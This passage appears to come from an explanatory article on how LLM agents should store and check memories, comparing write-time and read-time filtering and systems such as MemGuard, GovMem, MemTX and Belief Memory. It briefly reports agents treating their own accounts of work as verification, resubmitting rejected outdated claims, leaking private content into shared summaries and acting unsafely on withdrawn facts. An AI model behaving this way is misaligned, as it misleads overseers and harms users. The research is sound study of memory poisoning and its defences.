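| Delivery date promised to a customer | €15 | €85 | 0.85 | No |
| Contract with a penalty for lateness | €50 | €950 | 0.95 | No |

If the agent counted the page twice, it would get 0.86 instead of the correct 0.80, and one of these decisions would change. It would promise the customer a date, expecting a small gain, but the promise would lose the shop €5 on average.

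The agent can also check before it commits. If a call to the supplier would settle whether the claim is true, the agent could make the promise only when it is, which is worth €12 on average. The call is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than €12. For the draft reply, the same call would be worth at most 20 cents, because the agent would do nearly as well without it.

Ding and colleagues recommend checking whether the software can undo the decisions that depended on each stored item. Whether a decision can be undone also affects the threshold. If the shop could withdraw its promise and reduce the loss from €85 to €15, the threshold would fall from 0.85 to 0.50.

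A single decision to keep or discard a claim can't suit all four uses. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends setting the filter according to the application, since a medical agent must not miss a drug allergy but it's acceptable for a casual chat assistant to forget things. That works for an agent with one job, but the tile shop's agent writes both drafts and contracts from the same memory.

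### Filtering at writing or judging at use

Designers disagree about when an agent should do its main check on information. Some want a strict filter before anything is stored, so that everything the agent later retrieves has already passed the check. Others want the agent to store nearly everything, along with a record of where it came from, and judge the entries when a question comes up.

The best argument for strict filtering is that bad entries crowd out good ones. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, scored each incoming fact by its source's reputation and reliability and by how much it differed from what was already in memory. Low-scoring facts went to an archive outside the main memory. For comparison, they tested filtering at read time, with a language model scoring eight retrieved passages before the agent answered. The table shows the percentage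 of correct answers when there were eight false statements for every true one.

| Material | No filter | Filter at reading | Filter at writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts | 72.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| Claims from recent research papers | 45.2% | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| Invented drug data | 32.0% | 80.2% | 96.6% |

Filtering entries when they are stored helped most with the invented drug data, about which the model had no knowledge of its own. A filter at retrieval can only choose among the passages the search returns, and with enough false entries in memory, those passages may not include the true one. Filtering at retrieval also took nine language model calls per question, compared with one for filtering at storage.

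These results depend on good information about sources. In a separate synthetic test, Zahn and Chana deliberately gave the true facts better source labels, and a filter that used novelty alone reached only 58%. Removing the labels from the Wikipedia test lowered the result by only 1.4 points, but the filter still had a reputation score for each source. Web pages don't come with reliable reputation scores. A filter like this could also archive a correction from an unknown customer who has waited ten days for her tiles. A fairer comparison would be with a filter applied at reading that used the same source scores.

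*Mesh Memory Protocol* (2026) proposes the strictest filtering. It requires each agent to filter information whenever it writes to memory, so the agent's memory contains only its own rewritten versions of information it has accepted.

The opposing argument is that an agent can't know which details will matter before it hears the question. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, call this the write-before-query barrier. If a summary reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", the agent can't later say whether a snack is safe. Wang (2026), in *Mnemon*, expresses the argument in information theory:

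$$I(Y; M, \phi(H)) \le I(Y; M, H).$$

Here $Y$ is what the reply should convey, $M$ is the recent conversation, $H$ is the full history and $\phi(H)$ is the memory software's summary of that history. $I$ measures how much information the items after the semicolon give about $Y$. Because the summary is made from the history, it can lose information about $Y$ but can't add any.

The inequality doesn't help an agent find the right record among thousands, as Wang acknowledges. It also assumes that the history keeps the context in which each claim arrived.

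Wang's memory system, also called Mnemon, keeps dated records as written and has a fast model judge them when a question arrives. It answered 91.7% of questions about long conversations correctly. A system that used the same fast model to organise conversations in advance answered 84.4%, though the two also differed in other ways. Mnemon does build an index of topics and changing facts in advance, but the index points to the records without replacing them. Adding it raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

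Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that answers from summaries and opens the original records only when the summaries look inadequate. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% using summaries alone and 87.3% using the original records every time. It needed less than half as much input text as always reading the originals. But it opened the originals in only 72% of the cases where the summary was inadequate.

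Each approach did well against the failure it was meant to prevent. The tests by Wang and by Zhu and colleagues consist of questions about what people said in a conversation, so they reward a memory that keeps details and hardly test whether it resists lies. Zahn and Chana filled memory with false statements, but nearly all the true ones passed their filter, so its strictness did little harm.

The two views also differ less than they seem to, since Zahn and Chana archive what they reject and Mnemon doesn't show the model outdated records. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) distinguishes between choosing which entries enter the context window and deciding how the software words and arranges them there. Leaving an entry out prevents it from misleading the agent, but the agent also loses anything useful in it.

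Because anyone can publish on the open web, an agent should probably search only the entries from it that have passed a filter, and open the archive when those entries conflict or the stakes of a decision are high. The agent can ordinarily search all of its owner's messages, because they contain few deliberate falsehoods and a lost detail may matter.

### Four designs that place their checks differently

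Four designs show how much the choice of check matters: *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), GovMem from *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026), *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Design | What it checks | When it checks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGuard | Whether the agent's attempt worked and the lesson applies elsewhere | At writing, retrieval and merging | Failures that the verifier takes for successes |
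| GovMem | Independent support, contrary evidence and scope | At writing, often with a person's help | Routine output that looks like verification |
| MemTX | Authority, dates, conflicts and withdrawn premises | Before accepting a belief, before irreversible actions and after retractions | Copied content with no declared source |
| Belief Memory | How strongly each observation supports rival conclusions | At each new observation | Several reports with one origin |

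MemGuard stores lessons from the agent's own work. After each task, a language model scores the attempt on four criteria, including whether the evidence supports the result and whether the lesson would hold elsewhere. High-scoring lessons become active, while others stay provisional, become warnings or are rejected. MemGuard keeps the scores with the lessons so it can use them again when it searches memory or when two lessons conflict.

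Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with a system that used MemGuard's verifier only to filter memories before storing them. MemGuard did better in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points. On one set of website tasks, MemGuard succeeded 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% without this filter and 52.0% without the later management of stored memories. That management also merges duplicates and archives old lessons, so the stored scores may not explain the whole gain. The verifier agreed with human inspection 83–86% of the time. In a sample of 60 failures that the verifier had accepted as successes, the later management kept 38 out of active memory.

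GovMem handles claims that several agents repeat. It groups reports that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier source, then accepts the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person. Qi and colleagues tested it on 120 candidate memories from their own project. A rule based only on sources and scope accepted 105 of them, including 39 unsafe ones. GovMem accepted 31, including one unsafe one, but left 83 for people to review. A much simpler rule, which sent every claim without independent support to a person, was almost as safe. It accepted 88% of the good memories, compared with GovMem's 45%, and needed fewer reviews.

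In a harder test, reviewers examined 133 candidates from the records of outside coding agents and judged none safe to save automatically. Eleven had passed a verification check, usually because of routine test output or the agent's own account of its work. Qi and colleagues had picked difficult candidates, so zero out of 133 isn't a typical rate. But the result suggests that agents shouldn't treat text that mentions a test as evidence that a claim passed one.

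MemTX, by several of the researchers behind the shared-memory benchmark, starts from the principle that "a memory write is not a belief commit". In one of its examples, a support agent reads that an order qualifies for a refund and saves this as a tentative belief. Before accepting it, the software checks the source's authority or the agent's confidence. It also checks whether the claim is still valid, whether it conflicts with another record, and whether it depends on anything that has been withdrawn. The agent can't pay the refund while the belief is tentative. If the belief later proves wrong, the software withdraws the conclusions drawn from it and flags any payment already made.

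In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX led to no harmful refunds with any of five language models, which none of the eight alternatives achieved. Li and colleagues built the cases around the kinds of failure that MemTX addresses, so an independent test might be less favourable. Their harder cases also revealed two gaps. When an agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring the source, every system failed every time. When the software rejected an outdated claim, some agents submitted it again and succeeded.

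Before an action, even the strictest version of MemTX's check requires only that memory contain some fully approved belief, even one unrelated to the action. To apply the threshold $c/(b+c)$, the software would have to identify the claims each action relies on and judge those.

Belief Memory addresses a different problem, that an agent may settle on one explanation too soon. If an online service times out several times, an agent might save "the service has failed", stop using it and never discover that it works again. Belief Memory also stores the possibility that the service was temporarily limiting requests. In simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time when it stored rival conclusions and 29% when it stored only one.

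When an observation of strength $\Delta$ supports a conclusion with score $p$, the new score is

$$1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),$$

up to a maximum of 0.99. The rule has no test for a common origin. Suppose the supplier's page gives "five days" a score of 0.70, and the trade directory and the owner repeat the figure, each with a strength of 0.70. The score rises to 0.91 and then to 0.97, although all three reports come from the same promise. A single contrary report then reduces it to 0.25, however good the earlier evidence was. Under Bayes' rule, a contrary report with a ratio of 4 would only reduce the earlier probability of 0.80 to 0.50.

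Liao and colleagues say these scores measure confidence but aren't calibrated as probabilities. A designer therefore can't compare a score of 0.91 with a threshold of 0.85 without checking how often entries with that score are true.

### A rule for each channel

The agent should save the exact text it gets from tools and documents, along with its address, date and origin, and treat it as a report. Ordinary searches should return that text only if the source has a good record or an independent source agrees. Before a high-stakes action, the agent should query the source again or find one with different interests. Experiments on agents support keeping the original text, filtering out large volumes of false material and consulting a second record. The advice to build up track records and give less weight to claims that serve a source's interests rests mainly on analogy with people, along with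 tests in which researchers supplied this information in the prompt.

An agent should follow a user's instructions on matters that are hers to decide, but save her factual claims as her reports, with her reason for believing them if she gives one. It should ask how she knows when the answer could change an important decision. Experiments show that agents save users' doubtful claims as facts and then make more mistakes, and a small test by Kwon found that preserving hedges and attributions helped. The distinction between what a user is well placed to know and what she merely believes comes from philosophy, and the studies described here didn't test it as a rule for memory. MemTX puts all user input in its highest range of authority without making this distinction. The owner's guess that Lisbon tiles never crack in frost could therefore pass the first check even if the agent recorded little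 confidence in it.

An agent should label its inferences as inferences and link each one to its evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, also recommends keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories distinct. The agent should redo an inference when the evidence changes, and never count an inference as further evidence for itself. The ban on double counting follows from Bayes' rule, so it would hold even if people could easily tell their own thoughts from what they had heard.

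Experiments support the links. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), software that hid withdrawn facts at retrieval prevented every unsafe action as long as the agent saved nothing of its own. When agents could save notes, some saved conclusions based on a withdrawn fact. In 22 runs, such a note stayed active in memory because it looked new and the software did not hide it. In 19 of those runs, the next agent acted unsafely.

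An agent may draw on more than it links to, so *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) checks new entries against the wider interaction history as well as the attached source. For the tile shop, a useful entry would be "probably ships in five days, about 0.80, inferred from the supplier's page and the delivery records", with links to both. If the supplier later withdraws its promise, the agent can divide the odds by the page's ratio of 1.5, which lowers the probability to 0.73.
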